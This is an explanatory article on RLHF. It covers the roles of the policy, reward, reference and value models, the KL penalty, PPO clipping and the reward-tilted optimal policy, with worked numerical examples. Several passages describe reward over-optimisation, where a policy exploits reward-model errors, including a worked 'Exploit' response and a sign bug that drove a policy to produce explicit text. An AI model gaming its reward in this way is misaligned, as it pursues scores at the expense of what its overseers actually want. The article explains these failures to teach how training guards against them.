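# The policy, reward and reference models in RLHF, and what the reference model is for

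## Training a language model from human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. Annotators read several responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers fit a scoring model to those choices, then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher.

Training uses three models. The policy is the language model being trained. The reward model is a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, which is higher for responses people are expected to prefer. The reference model is a language model, usually a frozen copy of the initial policy, and training penalises the policy for diverging from it. The penalty is used because the reward model only approximates human judgement. Its scores are reliable for text that resembles its training examples, but training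 the policy to score higher tends to move its responses away from such text.

### A language model as a distribution

A language model takes a text and gives a probability to every token that could come next, where a token is a word or part of a word. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. If the program draws "all", the example model then gives "the" a probability of 0.77.

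Multiplying the probabilities along the way gives the probability of a whole response. For a prompt x and a response y made of tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, a policy π gives

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

So "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34, and the network that predicts tokens also defines a distribution over complete responses. For a response of several hundred tokens, the product becomes very small, so practitioners work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The log-probability of "all the" is −0.82 − 0.26 = −1.08. A log-probability is never above zero, and text is more likely when its log-probability is closer to zero.

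### From demonstrations to comparisons

After pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict tokens across a huge body of text, the model continues a prompt but does not reliably answer it. In an earlier draft of the same textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) reproduce an example from an early GPT model. When prompted to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model responded with another request, to explain the theory of gravity.

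Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual first repair. Developers collect prompts with good responses and continue training on them with the same next-token objective, lowering

loss = −[ln π(y₁ | x) + ln π(y₂ | x, y₁) + …]

where y is now the demonstrated response. If a demonstration continued "So long and thanks for" with "all", that token would add 0.82 to the loss at a probability of 0.44. Raising the probability to 0.9 would cut the contribution to 0.11. The model that comes out of this stage usually serves as the starting point for reinforcement learning, and a frozen copy of it as the reference model.

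In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out two limits of imitation. The SFT loss does not distinguish between inventing a fact and picking a different synonym, and it rewards copying poor demonstrations as well as good ones. Imitation also requires someone who can write the answer, which is harder than judging one. In *Lecture 1* of a course on RLHF, Lambert gives the example that most readers can tell which of two poems is better, but few could write a masterpiece.

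*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports that in early experiments, people asked to give responses absolute scores struggled to make fine distinctions consistently. Tests on synthetic tasks showed that comparisons were almost as useful as absolute scores. Comparisons are also noisy. When Ziegler and his co-authors themselves picked the best of four outputs, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. In the later InstructGPT project, labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022).

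The reward model learns from these choices to give each response a score. The difference between two responses' scores predicts how likely a person is to prefer one to the other, so a response that scores 2 points higher should be preferred about 88% of the time. The scores are estimates of what annotators would choose, based on a limited number of noisy choices between particular texts.

### Sample, score, adjust

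In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a reward and changes its policy, which is the rule it uses to pick actions. In each round of training a language model this way, the policy generates a response to each prompt in a batch, the reward model scores the responses, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more probable and the low-scoring ones less so. The next round uses new responses from the updated policy. Ziegler and colleagues used two million responses in a typical run. Nobody supplies correct answers, and the policy learns only from text it has produced.

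Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* contrasts training a language model from human preferences with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the example of a thermostat that begins by switching the heater on and off at random and slowly learns a sensible rule. Unlike the thermostat, a language model is already fluent and knowledgeable when reinforcement learning begins, and careless updates can damage those abilities.

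Training the policy can make the reward model's scores less reliable. Ziegler and colleagues trained their first reward model on samples from the initial language model, and they noted that if the policy came to differ greatly from that model, the reward model would be scoring a kind of text it had not been trained on. This is worse than an ordinary mismatch between training and use, because the updates move the policy towards whatever scores well, including text that scores well by mistake. Reward over-optimisation means pushing the score past the point where true quality stops rising or falls. Lambert lists symptoms including repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but ends in a badly wrong answer.

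One way to keep the reward model accurate as the policy changes is to collect new human comparisons throughout training. Ziegler and colleagues did this in some runs, retraining the reward model 19 times, but each round needs more human labour, and training has to pause if the labels fall behind. Another way, which needs less labour, is to use the reference model to keep the policy near the text that the reward model already covers. Ziegler and colleagues used both methods in those runs.

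Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that some such limit would be necessary even with a flawless score. They observe that a policy which maximises only average reward ends up putting all its probability on the single best-scoring text, or on a handful of texts if several tie. They grant that one might want only the best output for a task like summarisation, but argue that a full spread of probabilities is still useful, for instance as a measure of the model's uncertainty.

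### Measuring drift: KL divergence

Keeping the policy near the reference model requires a measure of how far apart two distributions are. RLHF uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a policy π and a reference π_ref choosing among tokens i, it is

KL(π, π_ref) = Σ π(i) × ln( π(i) / π_ref(i) )

The logarithm inside the sum is the log-ratio: positive where the policy gives a token more probability than the reference does, negative where it gives less. The divergence is the average log-ratio over tokens drawn from the policy. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Take a vocabulary of three tokens:

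| Token | Policy | Reference | Log-ratio | Policy × log-ratio | Reference × reversed log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.336 | 0.2355 | −0.1682 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.405 | −0.0811 | 0.1216 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.693 | −0.0693 | 0.1386 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | | 0.0851 | 0.0920 |

KL(policy, reference) is 0.085 nats. KL(reference, policy), which averages over tokens drawn from the reference, is 0.092 nats. Because the two values differ, KL is not a true distance, although people often call it "KL distance". Individual log-ratios can be negative, as they are for B and C, but the full average is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

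The log-ratios of the tokens add up over a whole response. If 100 tokens were each drawn from the distributions in the table, the divergence would be 8.5 nats. Ziegler and colleagues set a target of 8 nats in one experiment with continuations only 24 tokens long, which is a third of a nat per token, roughly four times the per-token divergence in the table.

RLHF uses the KL divergence with the policy first, KL(π, π_ref), often called the reverse KL. This direction is convenient because it uses samples from the policy, which is already generating responses for the reward model, so the reference model only has to supply probabilities for the same tokens. It also determines which changes are penalized most. If the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the policy raises it to 0.1, shrinking all the others in proportion, the divergence is 0.37 nats. The opposite change, from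 0.1 to 0.001, gives only 0.10 nats. The policy can therefore stop producing text that is likely under the reference model with a fairly small penalty, but it receives a large penalty for producing text that is very unlikely under the reference model, which is where a reward model is most likely to be unreliable.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) corresponds to the other direction of the KL divergence. In *Lecture 10* of the same course, Lambert shows that minimising the SFT loss is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence with the data distribution first and the model second, because the samples come from a fixed set of demonstrations.

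### Where the method came from

Frozen reference copies were in use before RLHF was applied to language models. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) took a recurrent neural network that had learned to predict the next note of a melody and trained it further with rewards for following rules of music theory. They did not expect hand-written rules to capture everything that makes a tune pleasing, so they also penalised the network for diverging from the note probabilities given by a fixed copy of the original. They applied the same method to molecules written as strings of characters. The penalty came from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent is penalised for departing from some default behaviour. Earlier KL control methods had used the policy's own previous iteration or a uniform distribution as the default. *Sequence Tutor* used a model trained on real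 data, so the penalty helped preserve what that model had learned.

That work did not use human comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues combined the two ideas in 2019, using GPT-2 as the language model and a reward model fitted to human choices. They used 5,000 comparisons for continuing a passage in a given style and 60,000 for summarising. In the style tasks, annotators judged only the style, so the penalty for diverging from the reference model also had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

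A year later, Stiennon and colleagues trained larger models to summarise Reddit posts. They fine-tuned on example summaries before the reinforcement learning, and measured drift from the resulting supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. Ouyang and colleagues then applied the procedure to general instructions. They used about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning, and labellers ranked between four and nine responses at a time. The method they used to train the resulting model, InstructGPT, became the standard recipe. It includes a penalty at each token for diverging from the SFT model.

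Some later methods replace the learned reward model with a verifiable reward, which a program computes by checking the response. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for this approach. In its version, a response earns a fixed reward if its final answer matches the known one or if it obeys a checkable instruction, and zero otherwise. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used such checks for mathematics, code and logic because learned reward models had proved open to exploitation in large-scale training.

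## What each model does in one training step

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a general reinforcement learning algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO uses a fourth network alongside the policy, reward and reference models. This value model, or critic, predicts at each point in a response how much reward is still to come. Its predictions make the policy's updates less noisy.

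All four networks are language models or modified language models, and developers often start them from the same weights. Reinforcement learning updates only the policy and the value model, while the reward model and the reference model stay frozen (Shen, Luo and colleagues, *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, 2026).

| Network | Usual starting point | Updated? | Input | Output |
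|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | SFT model | Yes | Prompt and the tokens so far | A probability for every possible next token |
| Reward model | SFT model with a new output layer, trained on comparisons | No | Prompt and finished response | One score |
| Reference model | Copy of the SFT model | No | Prompt and finished response | The probability of each token in the response |
| Value model | Copy of the reward model | Yes | Prompt and the tokens so far | Predicted total of the rewards still to come |

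### The policy generates and the reward model scores

A training step begins with a batch of prompts (512 in InstructGPT). The policy generates a response to each prompt one token at a time, and the program records the log-probability of each generated token. Generation stops when the policy produces a special end-of-text token or the response reaches a length limit.

The reward model then gives each finished response a single score. An ordinary language model ends in a layer that turns an internal vector into a number for every token in the vocabulary. To build a reward model, developers replace that layer with a "scalar head", which turns the same vector into one number. The head starts with random weights, but the rest of the network keeps its weights from earlier language training.

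The reward model's head outputs a number at every position in the text, but only the last number is based on the whole response. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation work with open models in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, and read the score only at the end-of-text token. In one of their examples, the first six outputs lie between −4.4 and −7.1, and the last is 0.65. The reward model's training never used the earlier outputs, so they don't measure the quality of a partial summary.

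A response that hits the length limit without an end-of-text token has no valid score, so Huang and colleagues assign it −1. This also encourages the policy to finish within the limit.

### How the reward model learns

Before reinforcement learning starts, developers fit the reward model to human comparisons. For each pair of responses to the same prompt, they lower

loss = −ln σ(r_w − r_l)

where r_w is the score of the response the annotator preferred, r_l is the score of the other one, and σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)) turns a difference in scores into a probability. If the preferred response scores 2 points higher, the loss is 0.13. With equal scores the loss is 0.69. If the preferred response scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. A pair in the wrong order also has the largest effect on the model, because the gradient with respect to the score difference has size 1 − σ(d), which is 0.12,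 0.5 and 0.88 in the three cases.

This loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to both would not change it, so the level of the scores is arbitrary. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so training does not directly teach the reward model whether a good poem should score higher than a good recipe.

Developers set the average level of the reward model's scores after training it. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero. Ziegler and colleagues also set the spread, scaling the scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on text from the initial language model. The level matters when the training program also assigns fixed scores. If ordinary responses scored about −5, a fixed score of −1 meant to penalise a missing end-of-text token would reward it instead. The spread matters because the program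 weighs the score against the KL penalty, and halving every score changes that balance as much as doubling β, the penalty's weight.

A ranking of four responses gives 6 pairs, and a ranking of nine, the most that InstructGPT's labellers saw at a time, gives 36. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, because each response in a ranking of nine would appear in eight separate updates. They then put all the pairs from one prompt into the same update. This way, the model processed each response only once, and its accuracy on new comparisons improved.

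The InstructGPT paper used one reward model with 6 billion parameters for policies of every size, up to 175 billion. Larger reward models could reach a lower loss, but their training was less stable, which made them a poor starting point for the value model. They would also have greatly increased the compute needed for PPO. In preliminary experiments, the 6B reward models led to equally strong policies. The final reward model started from a 6B GPT-3 that had been trained further on public language datasets, rather than from the SFT model. The paper attributes this choice to mostly historical reasons, and other starting points gave similar results.

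A reward model can be useful while making many mistakes. In Huang and colleagues' reproduction, the reward model with 1 billion parameters scored the summary people preferred higher in 63% of test comparisons, and the one with 6.9 billion did so in 69%. Some of these mistakes come from inconsistent labels. Stiennon and colleagues, who collected the comparisons, found that their labellers agreed with one another 72% of the time.

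Other mistakes come from the reward model itself. Stiennon and colleagues tested their reward models on summaries they had deliberately made worse. When they swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the 6.7B model scored the original higher 97% of the time. When they compared a post's title with the same title pasted twice, it scored the single title higher only 58% of the time. The 1.3B model usually scored a summary higher when "What should I do?" was added to the end, even for posts from a forum where people share embarrassing stories rather than ask for advice.

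The reward model and the policy often start from the same weights, and Ziegler and colleagues tried to make them one network with two output layers. They hoped that sharing would save computation and keep the reward model strong enough that the policy could not exploit it, but several attempts failed. They had at most 60,000 labelled examples for the reward model, against two million responses for the policy. To keep the shared network good at scoring, they had to train on the small labelled set many times, and the network overfitted. They kept two separate networks, and later projects did the same.

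### The reference model and the token rewards

Next, the program passes the same prompts and responses to the reference model, which computes the probability it assigns to each response token given the preceding text. The reference model doesn't generate any text itself. Because the whole response already exists, the model can compute the probabilities for all its tokens in one pass, which is much faster than generating the tokens one by one.

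The program combines the reward model's score with these probabilities to give every token its own reward. With β as the weight of the penalty, the reward for token t is

reward_t = −β × ln( π(y_t) / π_ref(y_t) )

and the last token also receives the reward model's score. Both probabilities depend on the prompt and the earlier tokens. Suppose a response has four tokens, the reward model gives it 2.0, and β is 0.1.

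| Token | Policy | Reference | Log-ratio | −β × log-ratio | Score | Token reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.693 | −0.069 | | −0.069 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.693 | +0.069 | | +0.069 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.099 | −0.110 | 2.0 | 1.890 |

The rewards add up to 1.890. Calculating the reward for the whole response at once gives the same total. The policy gives the response a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.054, three times the reference model's 0.018. The natural logarithm of 3 is 1.099, and 2.0 − 0.1 × 1.099 = 1.890.

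Token 3 gets a small bonus because its probability is lower under the policy than under the reference model. Such bonuses don't produce a gain on average. The policy draws this token only 20% of the time. The other tokens together have a probability of 0.8 under the policy and 0.6 under the reference model. If their relative proportions are the same in both models, drawing any one of them gives a penalty of 0.1 × ln(0.8 / 0.6) = 0.029. The average over all draws is 0.2 × 0.069 − 0.8 × 0.029, which is a net penalty of about 0.009. As in the earlier three-token example, the KL divergence cannot be negative even though single log-ratios can be.

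Shen and colleagues explain that, in practice, the program computes these rewards once, right after generation, and holds them fixed while it updates the policy. PPO handles this form of the penalty like any other reward, but there are other ways to estimate the penalty and add it to training.

A bug in one of Ziegler and colleagues' runs reversed one part of the reward, the reward model's score, while the other part, the penalty, still pushed the policy towards ordinary language. The policy learned to write fluent text that the reward model scored very low. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the policy soon produced only that, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

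### The value model and the advantage

The score of 2.0 arrives at the last token, although an earlier token may have determined how good the response was. The value model helps assign credit to individual tokens by predicting, before each one, the total reward still to come, including expected penalties. PPO uses these predictions to estimate each token's advantage, which is how much better the outcome was after that token than the value model had predicted.

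Suppose the value model's predictions before the four tokens were 1.5, 1.6, 1.4 and 1.7. The value after the last token is 0 because there is nothing left to predict. A token's prediction error is its reward plus the prediction after it, minus the prediction before it. Its advantage is that error plus λ times the next token's advantage, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1 that controls how much later errors count. Stiennon and colleagues used 0.95.

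| Token | Token reward | Prediction before | Prediction after | Error | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.100 | 0.340 |
| 2 | −0.069 | 1.6 | 1.4 | −0.269 | 0.253 |
| 3 | +0.069 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 0.369 | 0.550 |
| 4 | 1.890 | 1.7 | 0 | 0.190 | 0.190 |

Token 2 has a negative error because the value model's prediction fell after the policy drew it. With λ set to 0, PPO would make that token less likely, but with λ at 0.95 its advantage is positive because the response ended better than predicted. When λ is low, the advantage depends heavily on the value model, so the value model's mistakes bias it. With λ at 1, the advantage is just the rewards that followed minus the prediction, which avoids that bias but varies a lot from one response to the next.

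The program trains the value model on the same batch by reducing the squared difference between its predictions and a target. The target is the old prediction plus the advantage, so for token 1 it is 1.840. The value model has to keep learning because the rewards that follow a half-finished response depend on the policy, which keeps changing.

The value model is easily confused with the reward model, especially because developers usually start it as a copy of the reward model. The reward model scores finished responses, and its scores define what counts as good. The value model only predicts that score from a partial response, and it isn't needed after training. Huang and colleagues describe the trained value model as working like a reward model for every token.

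Ziegler and colleagues used one network for both the policy and the value predictions. Stiennon and colleagues separated them so that early updates to the value predictions would not damage the pretrained policy. In a direct comparison, separate networks reached clearly higher reward but needed more memory. Some newer algorithms drop the value model. GRPO, for example, compares several responses to the same prompt instead.

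### The clipped update

Once every token has an advantage, the program updates the policy to make tokens with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Generating responses is slow, so PPO uses each batch for several updates. From the second update onwards, the policy learns from text generated by a slightly older version of itself, called the sampling policy.

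PPO corrects for the difference with a ratio, the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the sampling policy. For a token with advantage A, it raises

min( ratio × A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it. With ε at 0.2, the setting in InstructGPT, the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2. Token 2 had a probability of 0.6 when the policy drew it, and its advantage is positive. Raising its probability improves the objective until it reaches 0.72, and going further brings no gain. If the advantage had been negative, the incentive to lower the probability would have stopped at 0.48.

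The "min" matters when a token's probability has moved in the wrong direction. Suppose updates for other tokens had pushed token 2's probability down to 0.4, a ratio of 0.67. The unclipped term is then smaller than the clipped one, so the "min" selects it, and the next update pushes the probability back up.

Schulman and colleagues compared this rule with alternatives on seven simulated robotics tasks. They scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result on each task gets 1. Clipping with ε at 0.2 averaged 0.82. With no limit on the update, the average was −0.39, because the trained policy did far worse than a random one on one task.

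Clipping limits the incentive to move the policy further, but it does not bound the probability ratio or the KL divergence, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out. All tokens share the same network weights, so an update that raises one token's probability can push another token's ratio outside the clipping range.

The number of updates per batch varies. Stiennon and colleagues went over each batch four times, while Ouyang and colleagues went over it once, in eight groups of 64 responses. At the first update on a batch, the current policy and the sampling policy are identical, so every ratio should be 1. Huang and colleagues turned off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, because it would give the same token different probabilities even with unchanged weights. With dropout on, the ratios would not start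 at 1, and the KL penalty would be unreliable too.

### Current policy, sampling policy and reference model

Three versions of the same language model now appear in the calculation. PPO papers often call the sampling policy the "old policy", which can be confused with the reference model because the reference model is even older. The table shows token 2 partway through an update.

| Version | When its weights change | Where its probability is used | Probability of token 2 |
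|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | At every update | Top of the PPO ratio | 0.66 |
| Sampling policy | Once per batch of responses | Bottom of the PPO ratio and top of the penalty's log-ratio | 0.60 |
| Reference model | Never, in the standard method | Bottom of the penalty's log-ratio | 0.30 |

The PPO ratio is 0.66 / 0.60 = 1.1, well inside the clipping range. The log-ratio in the KL penalty is ln(0.60 / 0.30) = 0.693 and stays at that value until the next batch. If the policy still gives the token a probability of 0.66 when it generates new responses, the log-ratio for the same token in the same context rises to 0.788, and its penalty rises from 0.069 to 0.079.

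Clipping cannot replace the reference model, because it limits change only from a starting point that moves with every batch. InstructGPT's training used about 256,000 responses in batches of 512, or about 500 rounds. If a token started with a probability of 0.001 and gained 1% of its current probability in each round, it would pass 0.1 after 463 rounds without coming near the clipping limit in any of them. The penalty measures the policy's distance from the reference model, so it grows as these small steps add up.

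The phrase "KL penalty" can also mislead, because it refers to two different penalties. Schulman and colleagues tested one as an alternative to clipping. It penalized distance from the policy that generated the samples, so it limited how far the policy could move in one round of updates. The RLHF penalty is based on distance from the reference model, and most RLHF systems that use PPO combine it with clipping.

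At the start of training, all three versions are the same model, so every log-ratio is zero. The program does not have to keep a separate copy of the sampling policy in memory for the update, because it has already saved the log-probabilities of the tokens that policy sampled.

### Memory and time

The two networks that training updates need far more memory than the frozen ones. A common arrangement, which Ouyang and colleagues also used, keeps 16-bit weights for calculation, a more precise 32-bit copy of them for updating, and an optimiser called Adam, which tracks two running averages for every parameter. That comes to 2 bytes for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for the precise copy and 8 for the averages, or 16 bytes per parameter. A frozen network needs only the 2 bytes for the weight. For four networks of 7 billion parameters:

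| Network | Bytes per parameter | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 16 | 112 GB |
| Value model | 16 | 112 GB |
| Reward model | 2 | 14 GB |
| Reference model | 2 | 14 GB |
| Total | | 252 GB |

The total would fill more than three of the 80 GB graphics processors (GPUs) that many laboratories used for this work, before counting activations, the intermediate results that a network stores during a calculation. The reference model accounts for less than 6% of the total. The value model needs eight times as much memory as the reference model, which helps explain why InstructGPT used a small one. At the same rates, InstructGPT's 175B policy would need 2,800 GB and its 6B value model 96 GB. A value model as large as the policy would also have needed 2,800 GB.

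The reference model also takes up little time. In *OpenRLHF*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024) timed their training software on 1,024 prompts with 7B models and 16 GPUs. Of the 471 seconds, generation took 263, the updates took 171, and computing log-probabilities and reward scores took 33, or about 7%. That share was also 7% for 70B models but 21% for 34B models, so it depends on how the networks are spread over the hardware.

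One way to further reduce the memory the reference model needs is to train the policy through a low-rank adapter, which keeps the original weights frozen and learns a small correction to them. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the correction might be the product of a 4,096 × 16 matrix and a 16 × 4,096 matrix. Training then adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The policy is the original model plus the correction, so switching the adapter off restores the starting model. If the starting model is the reference, the policy and the reference can share one set of large weights.

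The adapter saves even more memory on the policy. If it has 1% as many parameters as a 7B model, the policy and reference together need about 15 GB, compared with 126 GB for full training. The reference model's pass over the responses still takes time. Hu and colleagues also caution that adapters can reduce the trained model's performance.

Developers can also save memory and computation because a frozen model always gives the same probabilities for the same text. When the responses are fixed in advance, as in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on existing preference pairs, they can store the reference model's log-probabilities before training and then remove the model from memory. PPO generates new responses in every round, so it can't do this before training, but it needs the reference model only once per round because every update on that batch uses the same stored log-probabilities.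 For 512 responses of 1,000 tokens each, at 4 bytes per token, these take up about 2 MB.

Between those passes, the frozen networks can sit in the computer's ordinary memory, which is larger and cheaper than a GPU's. Huang and colleagues moved the reference and reward models there when they trained 6.9B policies on eight GPUs. Hu and colleagues also move Adam's running averages there, which frees 56 GB for each 7B network in training. Copying data back and forth takes time, however, and for larger models Hu and colleagues prefer to give networks their own GPUs. In their 7B test, the policy and the value model had four GPUs each, the reward model and the reference model had two each, and the remaining four held a second copy of the policy in software built for fast generation. Copying the updated weights to that second copy took about 4 of the 471 seconds.

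## The penalised objective and the policy it aims at

Over a whole response, the token rewards add up to the reward model's score minus β times the log-ratio. Averaging that total over the responses a policy π generates for a prompt x gives the objective that RLHF tries to maximise:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π, π_ref)

Here E means the average over responses y drawn from π. Training also averages over prompts, but each prompt has its own distribution over responses, so one can find the best policy for each prompt separately. For any β above zero, that policy has an exact formula that doesn't depend on the training algorithm.

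### Deriving the best policy

First, write both terms as a single sum over responses:

J(π) = Σ π(y | x) × [ r(x, y) − β × ln( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ]

Next, take −β outside the sum. The reward inside becomes −r/β. Because r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), it can move into the denominator of the log-ratio:

J(π) = −β × Σ π(y | x) × ln( π(y | x) / [ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) ] )

This is almost a KL divergence, but the values in square brackets don't usually add up to 1, so they aren't probabilities. Dividing them by their total, Z(x), turns them into a distribution:

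Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The square brackets therefore equal Z(x) × π*(y | x), and substituting that gives

J(π) = −β × KL(π, π*) + β × ln Z(x)

The last term is the same for every policy, so maximising the penalised reward J is the same as minimising KL(π, π*). This divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the only policy that maximises J, and the maximum value of J is β × ln Z(x). The penalty uses a different divergence, which measures distance from the reference model and does not depend on the reward.

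In *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, Lambert calls π* the "reward-tilted reference". Its probability for each response is the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so that the total over all responses is 1.

Developers can't compute π* directly because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are more than 10¹¹² possible continuations of 24 tokens, the length that Ziegler and colleagues used. Training instead adjusts the network's weights to bring its policy close to π* without computing the sum.

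Ziegler and colleagues tested how close PPO comes to the optimal policy when the reward is known, using a classifier's rating of how positive a text is. They estimated the optimum by drawing many continuations from the initial model and weighting each by exp(r/β). After two million training continuations, PPO's policies had clearly lower reward than the optimum at the same KL divergence. Longer training closed most of the gap. The comparison covered only fairly small divergences because the estimate would have needed too many samples at larger ones.

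### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. "Plain" is a dull answer with a reward of 0, and "Good" is a better one with a reward of 1. "Exploit" is a bad answer that the reward model mistakenly scores at 5. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01. The last column assumes that Exploit is really worth −1 and that the other two scores are correct.

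| | Plain | Good | Exploit | Average score | KL from reference (nats) | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.28 |
| π*, β = 5 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| π*, β = 2 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| π*, β = 1 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 2.76 | 1.67 | −0.23 |
| π*, β = 0.5 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 4.95 | 4.48 | −0.98 |

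As β falls, the average score keeps rising, while the true value rises slightly and then drops. Halving β squares the factor exp(r/β). For Exploit, the factor is 148 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.5, which far outweighs its low reference probability. Exploit becomes the most probable response once β falls below about 1.18.

At β = 1, the highest possible value of J is ln Z = 1.09. A policy identical to the reference has a J of 0.34. One that always produces Exploit gets a reward of 5 minus a penalty of ln(1 / 0.01) = 4.61, for a J of 0.39. The best policy mixes all three responses, and half of its output is Exploit, the bad one. The penalty limits the damage from a reward error only if β is large enough, given the size of the error and how rare the text is under the reference.

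If the reference model gave Exploit zero probability, π* would too, because zero times exp(r/β) is zero for any finite reward. A policy that gave Exploit any positive probability would have an infinite KL divergence from the reference model, and so an infinite penalty.

The same rule applies to good responses that the reference model would never produce. Language models normally give every token some probability, so exact zeros are rare, but very small probabilities have nearly the same effect. Suppose the reference model produces answers in a certain style with a total probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, and all other answers score equally. At β = 0.1, answers in that style would need to score 11.5 points higher than the others to make up half of π*'s output. In practice, the policy would almost certainly never generate such an answer, so training could not reinforce it.

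### The reference model as a Bayesian prior

Without the penalty, even a perfect reward leads to a policy that produces only the top-scoring text. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and they argue that better exploration would not prevent it, because the collapsed policy is the optimal solution to the unpenalised objective. In the example, removing the penalty gives Exploit a probability of 1. If Exploit's score were corrected to −1, Good would have a probability of 1 instead, and the policy would never produce Plain, even if Plain were only slightly worse than Good.

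The policy that maximises the penalised objective has the form of a Bayesian update. Bayes' rule multiplies each possibility's prior probability by its likelihood, the probability of the evidence if that possibility were true, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Korbak and colleagues treat the reference model as the prior and the evidence as a hypothetical observation that the response is "optimal", with a likelihood of exp(r/β).

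A likelihood cannot exceed 1, so they assume that rewards are never positive. Subtracting 5 from every score in the example meets this condition without changing π*. At β = 1, Bayes' rule then gives:

| Response | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.70 | 0.0067 | 0.0047 | 0.235 |
| Good | 0.29 | 0.0183 | 0.0053 | 0.265 |
| Exploit | 0.01 | 1 | 0.0100 | 0.499 |

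These are the probabilities of π* at β = 1. At β = 0.5 each likelihood is squared, as if the same evidence had been observed twice. Training adjusts the network to bring its output distribution as close as possible to the posterior, a procedure statisticians call variational inference.

This view separates choosing a bad target, as when a reward error gives Exploit half the probability, from failing to reach the target, as in Ziegler and colleagues' shorter PPO runs. Korbak and colleagues point out that a target need not come from a numerical reward. To stop a model from swearing, one could set the probability of every text with a swear word to zero and rescale the rest. A program could sample from that target without further training by generating text from the original model and discarding anything that contains a swear word.

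The Bayesian reading doesn't make the evidence reliable, however, because the likelihoods come from the reward model's scores, which contain errors. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β.

They also note that the Bayesian view had yet to explain why, in experiments by Bai and colleagues in 2022, average reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. The formula for π* suggests a partial explanation. If scores under the reference model are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, then π* raises the average score by σ²/β, at a divergence of σ²/(2β²). The gain is therefore σ × √(2 × KL). This would account for the pattern if policies during training resembled the optima for smaller and smaller values of β.

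### Is reinforcement learning the wrong frame?

Korbak and colleagues conclude that RL is not an adequate formal framework for fine-tuning language models. They argue that maximising reward without a KL term leads to degenerate text, while minimising a KL divergence works without RL. For example, Generative Distributional Control also trains a model towards a target distribution, but with the target as the first argument of the divergence. Its objective can't be written as an average reward over the policy's own samples, yet its results are comparable to those of RL with a KL penalty. They infer that such methods succeed because they minimise a divergence, not because they maximise reward.

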